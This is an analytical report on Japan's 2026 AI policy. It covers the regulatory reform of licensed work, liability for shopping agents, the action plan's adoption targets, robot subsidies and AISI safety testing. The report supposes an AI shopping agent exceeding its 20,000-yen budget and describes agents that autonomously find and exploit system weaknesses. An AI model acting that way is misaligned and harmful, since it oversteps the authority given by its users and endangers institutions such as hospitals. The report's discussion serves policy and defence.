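On 25 November Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that Japan would declare its aim to become a leading AI nation behind the United States and China. The government plans to include this goal, which is separate from Takaichi's order, in its three main national security documents, which it is revising by the end of 2026. Officials presented an outline of their economic security sections to the Liberal Democratic Party that day, and the party broadly approved.

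According to the outline, Japan's diplomacy and defence will depend on its economic and technological strength. The government therefore wants to rely less on foreign AI, invest heavily in self-driving technology and physical AI, and have technology that other countries can't do without. If foreign robot makers depended on Japanese gears and control software, for example, their governments would hesitate to cut Japan off from an AI model.

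The Liberal Democratic Party had used a similar phrase, "AI-driven nation", in the subtitle of its white paper in May, meaning a country that organises its work and government around AI. The security documents are instead about Japan's position among other countries. Jiji Press did not mention what measure would rank Japan third.

Yamaguchi, in his remarks to the reform council, compared AI to oil and critical minerals and divided it into five layers: applications, models, data, computing power, and the data centres and electricity behind them. He wanted Japan to develop its own technology, find more suppliers and work with friendly countries in each layer. The meaning of "third" depends on what is measured, because Japan could rank high in applications for factories and much lower in general models.

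The security aim and AX can support each other, since Japanese companies that use AI produce data for Japanese developers, but they can also conflict. If the best tool for a hospital runs on an American model, a rule that favoured Japanese models would reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI but leave nurses with a worse tool. The second plan's looser idea of sovereignty would let the hospital keep the American model as long as it had another one ready.

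## November 2026: rules that reserve work for people

Takaichi's second request asked for principles to guide ministries as they change rules that get in the way of AI. Three kinds of rule matter most. Some laws let only licensed people, such as lawyers and doctors, do certain work. Contract law assumes that a person decides what to buy. Many safety rules require someone to inspect a place in person or by eye.

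In October the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the economy ministry asked the public which rules hinder the use of AI, and received 274 submissions in 12 days. Companies complain more about uncertainty than about bans, according to the breakdown in 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026).

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| No standard for using AI lawfully | 74 |
| Rules written without AI in mind | 64 |
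| Firms hold back out of caution | 42 |
| Limits in private rules | 22 |
| Excessive burden | 17 |
| Limits on AI's functions | 7 |
| Outright ban | 5 |
| Other or no answer | 43 |

About two-thirds of the submissions fall into the first three groups. One respondent asked under what safety conditions a robot may move around an area with a risk of explosion. Answering that would mean writing a rule rather than abolishing one. The count covers only people who chose to answer, and a single ban can do more damage than 20 unclear rules. Still, the count suggests that ministries could remove many obstacles just by explaining how existing law applies to AI.

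### Lawyers, doctors and other licensed professions

A licence shows that someone has the necessary skill. It also lets the state discipline that person, for example by revoking the licence of a tax accountant who cheats clients. The state cannot discipline software this way, because software holds no licence.

The expert panel that met on 24 November has 12 members, including legal scholars, lawyers and heads of AI companies. 日本時事新聞 reported that officials gave the panel a paper sorting reserved work into seven functions: drafting documents, making assessments, certifying and auditing, advising, representing others, supervising, and physical work. Software alone could assist with the first five or take them over, while supervision and physical work also need cameras, robots or other equipment. The officials accepted that AI might be able to replace people in reserved work, but they ruled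 out doing so lightly because the laws reserving it protect people's lives, property and trust in institutions.

What a company may sell depends largely on who will use it.

| Type of AI | Used by a licensed professional | Used by the general public |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, such as a chatbot | Usually no problem if it only assists | May break the law if it in effect replaces reserved work |
| AI built for reserved work | Usually no problem if it only assists | Likely to break the law if replacing reserved work is its main purpose |
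| AI that supports or does work on site | Rules on permanent staffing may need to change; robots must be safe | Few cases so far |

A tax accountant can therefore let AI draft a return, but an unlicensed company that sold an "AI tax accountant" to the public would be taking a serious risk. It couldn't rely on the defence that the customer operated the software, because the officials say a service can be designed so that the customer's use of it counts as the company's own act.

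The rules are clearest so far for **legal work**. Article 72 of the Attorney Act forbids anyone but a lawyer to handle legal cases as a business for payment, for instance by giving opinions or representing a client. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry issued a guideline on how this applies to AI services sold to businesses. The test is whether the provider designed the service for disputes that have broken out or are almost unavoidable. A service not designed for them may generally research the law, draft and review documents, and help with in-house training or the investigation of a whistleblower's report, as long as it has no special functions for disputes and the provider guards against misuse.

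A small machine maker, for example, can generally use such a service to write a supply contract. But if the customer then refuses to pay and the firm wants the AI to write the court complaint, a service that does this would generally fall under the ban, as would one that writes settlement agreements. The ministry also told companies to avoid advertising that suggests their AI can replace a lawyer's judgement.

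The guideline explains Article 72 without changing it. If the government wanted unlicensed companies to sell AI that conducts disputes, parliament would have to amend the law. The guideline doesn't bind the courts either, and breaking Article 72 is a crime, so a cautious company may avoid offering some services that the guideline seems to allow. The guideline also doesn't cover services for private individuals. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer probably needs cheap legal help more than a company does, but is less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

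Under the Medical Practitioners' Act, only doctors may practise **medicine**. The health ministry explained in a 2018 notice that AI may help to find disease as long as a doctor makes the diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. But in the cancer screening that towns offer their residents, at least two doctors have to read each image. The ministry is considering whether one would be enough, and is to begin its study in fiscal year 2026 and reach a conclusion in 2027. According to the AI vendor TIMEWELL, AI would probably look for abnormal shadows first, and a doctor would then make the final judgement.

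In a town that screens 10,000 people, the change would cut the number of readings by doctors from 20,000 to 10,000. The ministry wouldn't need a new law, because its own screening guidelines require the second reader and a doctor would still see every image. Letting AI clear healthy images by itself would probably require a change to the act.

The remaining doctor may come to trust the AI too much. A second doctor who reads an image independently can catch what the first one missed. If the AI marks nothing and a tired doctor accepts that result, the town has lost its second reader without gaining a real substitute. Measuring the AI's accuracy alone would not show whether this happens, so the ministry should compare two doctors with one doctor using the AI, counting how many cancers each arrangement finds and how many healthy people it sends for further tests.

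Estate agents must still have a licensed specialist present when AI reads out the key facts about a property to a buyer. The government plans to clarify when the specialist does not need to be there.

The Japan Innovation Party, the junior coalition partner, wants to move faster. On 28 October it proposed issuing similar guidelines by the end of the year for tax accountants, patent attorneys, judicial and administrative scriveners, and labour and social security consultants. Businesses had also asked for clearer limits, and the private-sector members of the government's economic council raised the subject on 29 October. iNews24, citing the newspaper Yomiuri, reported that the government intended to set legal standards so that the bans on unlicensed practice would not block AI services.

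AI that drafts tax returns saves an accountant time, but the same AI sold directly to clients takes business away from the accountant. That gives the professions a reason to exaggerate the risks to the public, though the risks can still be real. Someone who buys bad tax advice may not find out until the tax office calls years later. But many people who would use an AI adviser don't have a professional now, so the fair comparison for them is with no advice at all.

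### A 50,000-yen order on a 20,000-yen budget

The panel's other subject was responsibility for what AI does on someone's behalf. In the officials' test case, a customer asked a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorised it to pay. The agent ordered a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepted the order. The case also involves the company that runs the shopping service and another that developed its ordering function.

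If the customer had sent a friend, the Civil Code would determine whether the purchase bound the customer. Under Article 99, a contract that an agent makes in someone's name and within the authority given binds that person directly. The friend would have gone over the limit, but Article 110 could still bind the customer if the shop had good reason to believe the friend was allowed to spend 50,000 yen.

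AI is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. A court could apply the rules on agents by analogy. It could instead treat the AI as a tool and the order as the customer's own. The customer might then rely on Article 95, which lets people cancel a contract they made because of an important mistake, though usually not if they were grossly negligent. A shop might argue that giving software access to a credit card without setting a limit was grossly negligent.

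| How a court might see the order | Is the customer bound? | Who bears the loss at first? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own order, with no right to cancel | Yes | The customer |
| The customer's own order, made by mistake | Not after cancelling | The shop |
| Like an agent's order that the shop had good reason to trust | Yes | The customer |
| Like an agent's order that the shop had no good reason to trust | No, unless the customer approves it | The shop |

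Much would depend on whether the shop could see the limit of 20,000 yen. An ordinary online shop receives an order and a valid payment, and has no reason to suspect a limit. If the agent had sent the limit to the shop's system, the shop could hardly claim to have trusted the order.

The loss may also be smaller than the price, because a customer who has to pay 50,000 yen still owns the earphones. If they sell for 40,000 yen, the loss is 10,000. If the shop has to take them back, it loses the cost of postage and perhaps part of their value. Either side could try to recover its loss from the shopping service, for example if the service had promised to respect budgets, and the service could claim against the developer if the ordering function was faulty. But few people would go to court over 10,000 yen, so the loss will usually stay with whoever bears it first.

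The officials listed each party's duties but did not decide who should pay. They said the developer should design the function properly, the service provider should design its service well and explain it, and the customer should look after passwords and permissions and check individual purchases. But the agent saves much less time if the customer has to check every purchase.

Maruyama, a civil law scholar who sits on both the reform council and the panel, had set out the main options in October. The simplest is to make the agent ask a person before it signs or pays. This fits present law, which assumes a human decision, and it reassures users, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). Maruyama considered it unsuitable for transactions that have to be fast. For those, she wanted conditions that let AI judge contract terms without being tricked, and a second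 AI that can stop the first if it goes out of control. She also asked for rules on who bears the risk of unexpected behaviour, and for records of what the AI did.

Confirmation would work well for the earphones. It takes the customer a few seconds and would have prevented the dispute. A limit enforced by the payment company would be even more reliable, since it would apply even if the agent misread its instructions. Neither would help much if the agent stayed within budget but bought the wrong thing a hundred times in a minute.

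The panel will also discuss insurance, accident investigations, deals between two AI systems and the use of the Product Liability Act. The act covers injuries that defective goods cause and damage they do to other property, so it would do little for the customer with the earphones but could matter a great deal to a care home resident whom a robot drops. Victims of AI often struggle to prove what caused the harm, since outsiders can't easily see how the system reached its decision. The officials fear a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has to answer for the harm, and want to act before such services become common.

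Professor Tokutsu raised a further problem for consumers at a separate panel of the Consumer Commission. The company behind an agent may have interests that conflict with the user's. If the shopping service earned a commission on expensive earphones, the 50,000-yen order might be deliberate. Logs would help, provided the customer or a court could obtain them.

The government doesn't expect quick answers. Work on liability will continue in 2027 and feed into the reform council's summary in June.

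### Checks in person and by eye

The national government had already searched its laws for "analogue" rules, such as those requiring in-person inspections. The officials told the panel that the government had completed about 99% of the changes it considered necessary.

The officials gave the example of a city that checks how much land farmers have planted. With satellite images and AI, the city needed about 40 people instead of about 300, and the total time fell from about 2,100 hours to 320. Each person still worked seven or eight hours, so the saving came from sending fewer people into the fields. The officials chose this one city to make their point, but the work is typical of what small towns struggle to staff.

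Changing a rule saves nothing until people use the new method. In June the Digital Agency (デジタル庁) asked ministries to keep telling local governments and industries about the changes, in *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026). One success story in the document was a digital service for field surveys that the company LAND INSIGHT developed with the city of Minamisoma. By then 120 municipalities, roughly 7% of Japan's total, had tested or adopted it.

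Local governments also have their own analogue rules. 日本時事新聞 reported that only 34% had started to review them, and that 58% of towns and villages had not decided when they would. The smallest places are therefore the slowest to change, although they have the fewest staff to carry out inspections. A town with one computer specialist may have nobody to do the review.

The government will check more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could take over tasks that now require a person to be present or to look at something, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles*. The new review goes further than earlier changes. For example, an earlier change might have let an engineer inspect a bridge through a drone's camera instead of climbing it, and the government is now asking whether AI could also judge the pictures.

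The government plans to present its policy on how to proceed with the review by March 2027, and the changes themselves will come later. Officials may find that some of the 16,000 rules already allow AI or should stay as they are.

Ministries will need to find out what each inspection achieves before they replace it. A worker who walks through a tunnel to look for cracks may also smell gas or hear a failing pump. If AI finds more cracks than the worker, it would pass a test on cracks, but the tunnel could still become less safe. Sensors might detect the gas and the failing pump, as long as somebody remembers to include them.

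The officials also want to look at rules that discourage AI indirectly. Some procedures require a new review every time a product's performance improves, which suits equipment such as boilers better than software that changes every month. Some public contracts pay by the amount of labour, so a contractor paid for each day an inspector works would lose money by using AI to finish in half the time.

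### Five principles, still in draft

The principles are meant to give all ministries the same starting point for such decisions. In the draft of 24 November there were five:

1. redesigning work and rules on the assumption that AI is available
2. keeping people in charge
3. improving rules quickly as technology changes
4. starting from users' needs and leaving nobody out
5. avoiding dependence on a single country or supplier

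The second and fourth principles were not among the headings in the October draft. According to 日本時事新聞, that draft instead had one principle on data that AI can read and another on cooperation between government and business. The officials therefore gave people a more prominent place after the first discussions.

They also made the most important sentence more precise. In October they proposed using advanced technology "in principle" where it compares well with human work. The November version requires someone to confirm first that the technology is at least as accurate or safe as a person. Users should know when AI is involved and be able to ask for a human or for redress. People who can't or don't want to use AI should still receive the services they need.

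At present a company has to persuade a ministry to allow AI. Under the principle, a ministry would need a reason to insist on a person once AI had passed the test. Much would then depend on who runs the test, because it would offer little protection if the seller of a crack detector could certify its own product.

The interim report of 7 December calls for a redesign of rules around AI but says that people should make the final decisions and bear final responsibility. The principles were still only planned at that point, and Kihara's deadline for them was the end of the year. Jiji Press reported that the government had shown a plan to draw them up, and it described the report's measures as based on the "planned" principles. Even once adopted, the principles will only guide the ministries, and Article 72 will apply to AI companies as before until parliament changes it.

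Neither the second plan nor the phrase "people make the final decisions" specifies how closely people must watch AI. In cancer screening, the phrase means that a doctor looks at every image. For the earphones, it could mean that the customer approves each order or only sets a budget in advance. The stricter reading protects people better but loses much of the time that AI could save. It could even cause harm where AI is clearly more accurate and people wrongly overrule it.

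It is just as unclear who would bear final responsibility. In the earphone case, the principle rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle which of the people or companies involved is responsible. Similarly, if a hospital using AI misses a tumour, the doctor, the hospital or the maker of the AI could be held responsible. Doctors would have good reason to object if they had to approve hundreds of AI readings a day and take the blame for every error.

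### The Regulatory Reform Council's agenda

Much of the detailed work falls to the Regulatory Reform Council, which met on 27 November. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that Takaichi asked the council to prioritise measures that carry out the growth strategy and to create conditions in which companies can try new things.

The council has 17 members and 39 specialist members. Nakamuro, who had complained in October about ministries working against each other, leads its group on AI and digital reform. The group's list for the rest of the year includes the new check of analogue rules, the boundary between licensed work and AI services, and easier trials of physical AI. It will also look at shopping by AI agents. The group on medicine and care will clarify what AI may do in medicine, and take up health data and online sales of medicines.

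Officials want to start with a goal, such as a town where people can get to hospital without driving, and identify the rules that block it. They also prefer to learn about risks from trials and keep updating the rules, instead of settling everything in advance. In a Cabinet Office draft from June, officials had proposed setting deadlines for each reform according to how fast the technology develops, and writing laws that ministries can update more easily.

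The council's members don't all want the same kind of reform. Soichiro Takashima, the mayor of Fukuoka, proposed that laws list what they forbid or restrict and allow everything else, without detailed instructions on method. That would help a company with a new idea that no rule mentions, but it would do less for the 74 respondents who said they lacked a standard. It would also leave the public exposed to harms lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

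Seven council members, among them lawyers, academics and company heads, were more cautious in June. They wanted rules to specify the result and leave the method open. For example, a law could require a railway to find every crack above a certain size and let it choose between engineers and AI. But they described their aim as modernising rules, which can mean adding new ones or tightening old ones where the risk is high enough. They also wanted stronger enforcement, so that companies that follow the rules don't lose out to those that ignore them, and more predictability for AI companies about how the law will apply to them. Three of the seven, including Nakamuro, now lead working groups, so this view is likely to be influential.

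Kyoko Yoshinaga had made a similar case to the reform council. She said other countries were watching Japan's mix of voluntary guidelines and existing laws with interest, but that Japan needed to review its laws on medicine, transport and workplace safety because of AI that acts on its own.

The Regulatory Reform Council expects to deliver its recommendations around May 2027, but can give opinions earlier on urgent matters. In 2026 it delivered them on 29 June, and the cabinet adopted a plan for carrying out regulatory reform about three weeks later, on 21 July. At the same pace, the cabinet could decide on the next round in June 2027. Any change that needs a new law would then have to go through parliament.

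## 7 December 2026: the action plan

The reform council approved the action plan on Monday 7 December 2026 at the prime minister's office, in a meeting chaired by Kihara and Furukawa. The plan sets targets for industries short of workers. By 2030 or 2031, the government wants half of construction firms and half of hospitals to use AI, care staff to work 30% less overtime, and 10,000 self-driving vehicles to run in public transport. The fullest account is a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which Awani published in Malay.

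The council also compiled its interim report that day, but only one of the three things Takaichi had ordered, the action plan, was clearly complete. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* that the government still had to write the principles, and neither agency described a picture of AX.

### What kind of document it is

The council adopted the action plan. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji Press mentioned a cabinet decision on it, so it has weaker standing than the AI Basic Plan, which the AI law requires and the cabinet approves. The ministers on the council have committed themselves to the targets, but employers such as hospitals have no duty to meet them or to use AI at all.

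It is less clear who has to do what. Akazawa was responsible for writing the plan, but the health and transport ministries oversee most of the fields it covers. The agencies did not name a minister for any of the targets, or report any budget, subsidies, shared data or training for them. Some of this support may come with the fiscal 2027 budget, which the government was still preparing.

Kyodo reported that the council had agreed to review about 16,000 laws and rules by March, while Jiji Press reported that the government would present a policy for the review by then. Jiji's version is more plausible, because officials would have to review about 200 laws and rules every working day to finish by the end of March.

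### The targets

| Field | What AI should do | Target | Date | Baseline reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Streamline tasks such as preparing documents | Half of firms use AI | 2030 | None |
| Construction | The same | Save work equal to that of 25,000 technical and 23,000 administrative staff | 2030 | None |
| Medicine | Lighten the workload | Half of hospitals use AI | 2031 | None |
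| Medicine | The same | Turnover of nurses and other professionals down 30% | 2031 | None |
| Care services | Support staff; no task named | Average overtime down 30% | 2031 | None |
| Logistics | Shorten drivers' loading, unloading and similar tasks | Time spent on them down 17% | 2030 | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Public transport | Drive | 10,000 self-driving vehicles | Fiscal year 2030 | None |

Jiji Press described the targets as covering the effects of both AI and digital technology. If so, a care home that cut overtime by replacing its paper rota with an ordinary online calendar would help the government reach its targets without using any AI.

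### Construction: the work of 48,000 people

Someone on every building site has to write daily reports, label photographs and fill in safety forms. The government wants AI to take over enough tasks like these by 2030 to equal the work of 48,000 people. The number of people who would have to use AI to reach this target depends on how much time each of them saves.

The Cabinet Office cites an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could together cut working time by 17.2%, or a little over 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. If AI saved staff at construction companies that much time, about 145,000 technical and 134,000 administrative workers would have to use it. If it saved them only half an hour a day, the numbers would rise to 400,000 and 368,000.

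| Time saved per user each day | Users needed | Firms needed, with ten users each | Firms needed, with two users each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 minutes | 279,000 | 28,000 | 140,000 |
| 30 minutes | 768,000 | 77,000 | 384,000 |

At 80 minutes a day, 2,800 large builders with 100 users each could therefore meet the workload target by themselves. But the government also wants half of all construction firms to use AI, which it can't achieve without the small ones. Officials who cared only about that figure could give every two-person firm a free chatbot account, which would save very little work.

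The workload target equals only 0.4% of the 12 million workers in Mizuho's estimate for the whole economy. Its small size makes it more believable, but it also means the government has set a date for little of the promised saving in one of the industries that needs it most.

The target also concerns paperwork. "Technical" staff here probably means the engineers who plan and supervise sites. AI that writes their reports would speed up a project delayed by a lack of engineers' time, for example because one engineer had to look after three sites, but would do much less for a project waiting for carpenters.

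### Is half of all firms a lot?

InfoCom Research's survey of July 2025 is the closest thing to a baseline for the two adoption targets. It found that 17.7% of workers in construction and 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare had a workplace that used or was testing generative AI, 日本時事新聞 reported. These are shares of workers, while the targets are for shares of firms and hospitals, so the figures give only a rough idea of how far each sector is from 50%.

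If "use" is defined loosely, the targets are not very ambitious. In the communications ministry's survey, the share of Japanese firms using generative AI for at least one task rose by 31 percentage points in a single year. Construction firms are smaller and less digital than the firms in that survey, but they have until 2030, and many could meet the target once their accounting software adds an AI feature.

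The targets would be hard to reach if the government counted only firms that had rebuilt work around AI. Half of all builders would have to do so by 2030, but in the same survey, at most 11.9% of the Japanese respondents said their firm had done so for any one kind of work.

### Nurses who stay and carers who go home on time

The government chose targets for hospitals and care services that staff would notice. If a hospital with 200 nurses loses 20 of them a year, a 30% fall in turnover would reduce that to 14. The hospital would have six fewer nurses to recruit and train each year, and patients would see more experienced nurses.

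Measuring turnover has an advantage over counting hours saved. A hospital could use AI to save each nurse half an hour of note-taking and then give her more patients. If she was as tired as before and left anyway, the saved hours would still look good in a report, but the hospital would do worse against a turnover target.

But nurses leave for many reasons, including pay, night shifts and family, so a pay rise could reduce turnover without any AI. Turnover also includes nurses who move to another hospital, which leaves Japan with as many nurses as before. To find out whether AI eases the national shortage, the government should also count how many people leave nursing altogether.

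The overtime target for care has a similar limit. If Japan's roughly 2.15 million care workers average as much as ten hours of overtime a month, a 30% cut would save an average of three hours each. The total would equal the hours of about 40,000 full-time jobs, or 7% of the 570,000 extra care workers Japan expects to need by 2040.

Even those 40,000 jobs would provide no extra care, because the carers would spend the saved hours at home. That could still be the right use of AI, since better hours may persuade people to stay in care work or to enter it. But a manager could cut overtime by accepting fewer residents. The overtime figure would then improve while more old people went without help, so the government would have to track the number of people served as well.

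### Lorries and self-driving buses

Logistics is the only field with a reported baseline. Kyodo reported that the government wants drivers to spend 17% less time on tasks such as loading and unloading than they did in fiscal year 2024. A driver who spends three hours a day on such tasks would save about half an hour.

In road haulage, saved time could quickly become extra output. Japan has tightened the limits on drivers' overtime, so every hour they spend at a loading bay leaves them one less for driving. AI could help by giving each lorry a time slot, so that they don't all arrive at once. But a haulier can't do this alone, because the warehouse controls the loading bay. The government would have to persuade the haulier's customers to change their routines too.

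The target of 10,000 self-driving vehicles is by far the boldest in the plan. In April 2025 Japan had eight level 4 services, in which the vehicle drives itself under set conditions without needing a person to take over. That number comes from *デジタル行財政改革の更なる深化と加速について* (2025), slides by Masaaki Taira, then the minister for digital administrative and fiscal reform. His successor, Matsumoto, counted nine places by December 2025. Ten thousand vehicles would be about six for every municipality in Japan.

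According to the prime minister's office, Kihara said on 7 July 2026 that Japan first needed changes to its rules, a body to investigate the causes of accidents, and a design for the wider system, including traffic control. He also wanted a way for public bodies to buy vehicles together. A town that orders one self-driving bus pays a high price, but if 100 towns order five each, a manufacturer has a reason to build a production line.

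The Regulatory Reform Council doesn't expect to report on the rules until around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞. Fiscal year 2030 ends in March 2031, so manufacturers and towns would have less than four years from the report to put almost all of the 10,000 vehicles on the road.

The effect on the driver shortage also depends on whether vehicles with safety drivers count toward the 10,000. Such vehicles are useful for learning, but they don't reduce the number of drivers needed. If all 10,000 ran without a safety driver and each did the work of two drivers on different shifts, they would replace 20,000 people, about 2% of the shortage of drivers and machine operators that Matsumoto's slides projected for 2040. That many drivers could still keep a lot of rural bus routes running.

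### What the robot makers asked for on 12 November

Robots could do some of the physical work that software can't, such as carrying materials or lifting patients. Kihara had therefore asked Akazawa in October to work with Furukawa on measures to secure Japan's strength in physical AI, according to the prime minister's office. Neither news agency mentioned any such measures in the action plan apart from the self-driving vehicles.

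Takaichi had assigned the robot makers' requests to a different document, the growth implementation plan. Her office did not publish the names of the companies she met on 12 November. 日本時事新聞 compared the companies' requests with the plan's 6 November outline.

| What the companies asked for | Matching item in the outline |
|---|---|
| Support for Japanese robots and key parts, from research through trials to mass-production sites | New measures to strengthen the development, design and manufacture of robots and parts |
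| Faster development of a Japanese AI base | A Japanese model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images |
| A government scheme for gathering data, like GENIAC, its existing programme for AI developers | A robotics centre with mock-ups of real workplaces |
| Several years of help for buyers, to support early demand | Support for adopting AI robots |

The outline, which already covered all four subjects, was six days old when the companies met Takaichi, so the overlap doesn't show that the meeting changed anything. She added an instruction to state what the support will be and what budget it needs, in a way that lets companies plan ahead. The government has agreed with the robot makers, but it will not have met their main requests until the growth implementation plan appears with amounts and years.

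The request for a Japanese AI base is the furthest along. The economy ministry has selected companies, including a new one called Noetra, to receive 387.3 billion yen in support for developing Japanese AI, partly for running robots.

The companies want help for makers and buyers together because each side is waiting for the other. According to the government's July investment roadmap, makers don't see enough demand to risk mass production, but without it the price stays too high for demand to grow. A subsidy for makers alone could leave them with robots nobody buys, while a subsidy for buyers alone could run out before the price came down.

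The government plans to create some of the first demand itself, through public purchases for disaster response, construction and defence. It also wants to run robots in copies of factories, shops, care facilities and homes, and use the data to improve the models that control them. For example, a robot could practise handing over a cup in a mock bedroom many times before doing so for a resident.

At the meeting, Takaichi repeated two goals for 2040. The first is to put about 10 million AI robots into use. 日本時事新聞 could not find that number in the growth strategy or its roadmap. The economy ministry set the target at the end of June for 18 fields, including manufacturing and medicine, according to *因應缺工 日本政府新目標* (TechNews, 2026). Meeting it at an even pace from 2027 would take more than 700,000 new robots a year.

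The second goal is for Japanese makers to reach sales of 20 trillion yen, about a third of the world total the government expects. Japan has about 70% of the market for industrial robots, which the roadmap puts at 0.8 trillion yen, but only a little over 10% of the 2.8 trillion yen market for service robots, which work in shops, care and homes. On those figures, Japanese sales come to about 0.9 trillion yen and would have to grow more than twentyfold, mostly in service robots.

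Takaichi told the companies that physical AI does not take people's jobs but lets people and robots work side by side where labour is short. That is probably true of a care home with empty posts, but it is less certain for cleaners and packers, whom economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research class as easy for such robots to replace.

It was probably sensible to leave most robots out of a plan with targets for 2030 and 2031. Hirano of Cinnamon AI expects major results from physical AI only from 2033. But until then, at least, the government is relying mainly on software to ease the workload in jobs that are largely physical.

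### Small firms need someone to set it up

In October the government had planned to accompany the action plan with help for small firms. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji Press mentioned such help on 7 December. Such help matters a great deal in construction, where the government can't reach half of all firms unless it includes small ones.

A Digital Agency panel had discussed the problem three weeks earlier. Officials told it that small firms outside the big cities can't easily train or hire their own AX specialists, and suggested training people from outside the firms to help them, according to 日本時事新聞's *次期デジタル人材目標、「230万人」型から就業・処遇へ 検討会が論点整理* (2026).

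The council set its adoption targets before the government knew how many such people Japan needs. The Cabinet Office began preparing a survey of firms in November and expects estimates by February or March 2027. The survey's categories include people who can fit AI to a firm's work, install it and keep improving it.

The number may be manageable. If one adviser could set up AI at 20 small builders a year, 1,250 advisers could reach 100,000 builders in four years. It would be harder to find advisers who understand building sites as well as software. An adviser who knows only software might automate a form that the builder doesn't need.

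### Adoption or results?

The targets for construction firms, hospitals and self-driving vehicles measure adoption, while those for turnover, overtime and drivers' time measure results. The target of 48,000 jobs' worth of work in construction falls between the two, because nobody can count it directly. Officials would probably have to estimate it by multiplying the number of users by the time they report saving, and users may overestimate that time or forget the time they spend correcting the AI.

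By including results, the action plan improves on the second AI Basic Plan, which had no numerical targets, and follows what Furukawa's paper proposed in October. But the results are useful only with baselines. Without one for care, the government could choose a year with unusually high overtime as its starting point and be halfway to its target before any care home had bought new technology.

Kyodo and Jiji Press quoted no reactions from hospitals, builders, unions or opposition parties in their first reports. Ema had already warned of the main danger in 2025, which was that offices would install AI just to meet a usage target. The government had a similar problem with its target for digital skills. It aimed to train 2.3 million people by the end of fiscal year 2026 and reached about 2.44 million a year early, but members of the Digital Agency's panel then complained that nobody had properly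 assessed the quality of the results. Officials acknowledged that the new skills had not necessarily led to jobs or better pay, and they are now considering targets for jobs and pay instead.

Kihara had asked for a plan that would ease labour shortages quickly. Individual measures may work fast, since a nurse can start dictating her notes within days. But the earliest targets are for 2030, and neither agency reported any milestones before then. The government could find out much sooner whether AI reduces turnover by comparing hospitals that adopt it in 2027 with similar ones that have not. If turnover fell equally in both groups, AI would probably not be the reason, and the health ministry would still have several years to try something else.

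## Into 2027: the safety rules still to be written

The government set its adoption targets before finishing the safety rules. Kihara had put off stronger AI governance until after the New Year, when ministers were to write it into the government's next plans, according to the prime minister's office. But work on the AI law and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) went ahead, and by the end of November officials had outlined a bill with penalties.

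The bill is aimed at companies that provide the most capable models. Guidance for everyone else, including the hospitals and care homes that use AI, is taking longer.

| Safety work | Position in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI law | Outline of a bill | Submission to parliament in 2027 |
| Guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Update under way | New version in March 2027 |
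| Responsibility for what AI agents do | Expert panel at work | Summary around June 2027 |
| Third AI Basic Plan | Discussions that will feed into it | Around June 2027 |

The communications and economy ministries jointly publish the business guidelines, which are voluntary. An expert panel began updating them on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). Officials proposed separate advice for developers, providers and users of AI agents and robots. They want agents to have only the permissions a task requires, and machines to stop when something goes wrong. A hospital's ordering agent, for example, would need access to the supplier's catalogue and a spending limit, but not to patient records.

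Another group has been revising the guidelines' list of AI risks since August. Officials have not published their papers from its first three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). A care home therefore can't yet tell which risks it will be asked to consider under the new version.

### AI that can carry out a cyberattack

The question became more urgent in 2026 with models such as Claude Mythos. Jiji Press reported that officials had such models in mind when they drafted the second AI Basic Plan. In the Cabinet Office's July version, officials described agents that could find a weakness in a system, build an attack, carry it out and correct their own mistakes. They wrote that AI was already finding previously unknown weaknesses.

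An ordinary chatbot might explain to a criminal how such an attack works, but the criminal would still need the skill to carry it out. An agent could carry it out itself. If it failed to get into a hospital's billing system, it could read the error message, change its approach and keep trying all night. One person could also run many agents at once, so small hospitals that were never worth a skilled attacker's time could become targets.

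Japan's main response is Project YATA-Shield, the cybersecurity programme in the second plan. Officials are checking government systems with advanced AI. They are also starting protective work in finance and a few other fields, and will then extend it to more industries. In addition, they are training specialists, working more closely with foreign governments and AI developers, and urging software makers to use AI to look for flaws. AISI is to collect information on how good each model is at attacking and defending computers.

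The same model can help both attackers and defenders, and a defender who gets it early can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. But AI may find a flaw in an hour, while a hospital could take months to repair it if the maker of a scanner has to test the new software first. Government warnings will therefore help most where someone has the time and skill to act on them, and the small institutions that the government wants to adopt AI often have neither.

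### What AISI can test

On 10 July Takaichi committed the government to being able to do its own evaluations of high-performance AI. AISI, part of the public Information-technology Promotion Agency, is mainly responsible for this work. Under the second plan, AISI will test powerful models for dangers to national security, gather reports of flaws and incidents from other countries, and help write guidelines and international standards. It will also study technical controls, such as guardrails that stop a model from answering dangerous questions.

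AISI needs more technical staff and better facilities for this. The government promised both in the plan but gave no staff numbers or budget. Takaichi said in July that she would bring in outside technical experts and build a government organisation comparable to those abroad, according to the prime minister's office. Without those figures, nobody can judge whether AISI is on course to reach that standard. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes different experts from testing whether it can attack a power grid, and AI companies want to hire many of these experts too.

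For Japan's AISI, access to the models matters as much as staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before their release by agreement with the developers. Japan plans to exchange views on testing and standards with the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. That could save Japan's AISI from repeating their work, but it wouldn't give it access to the models.

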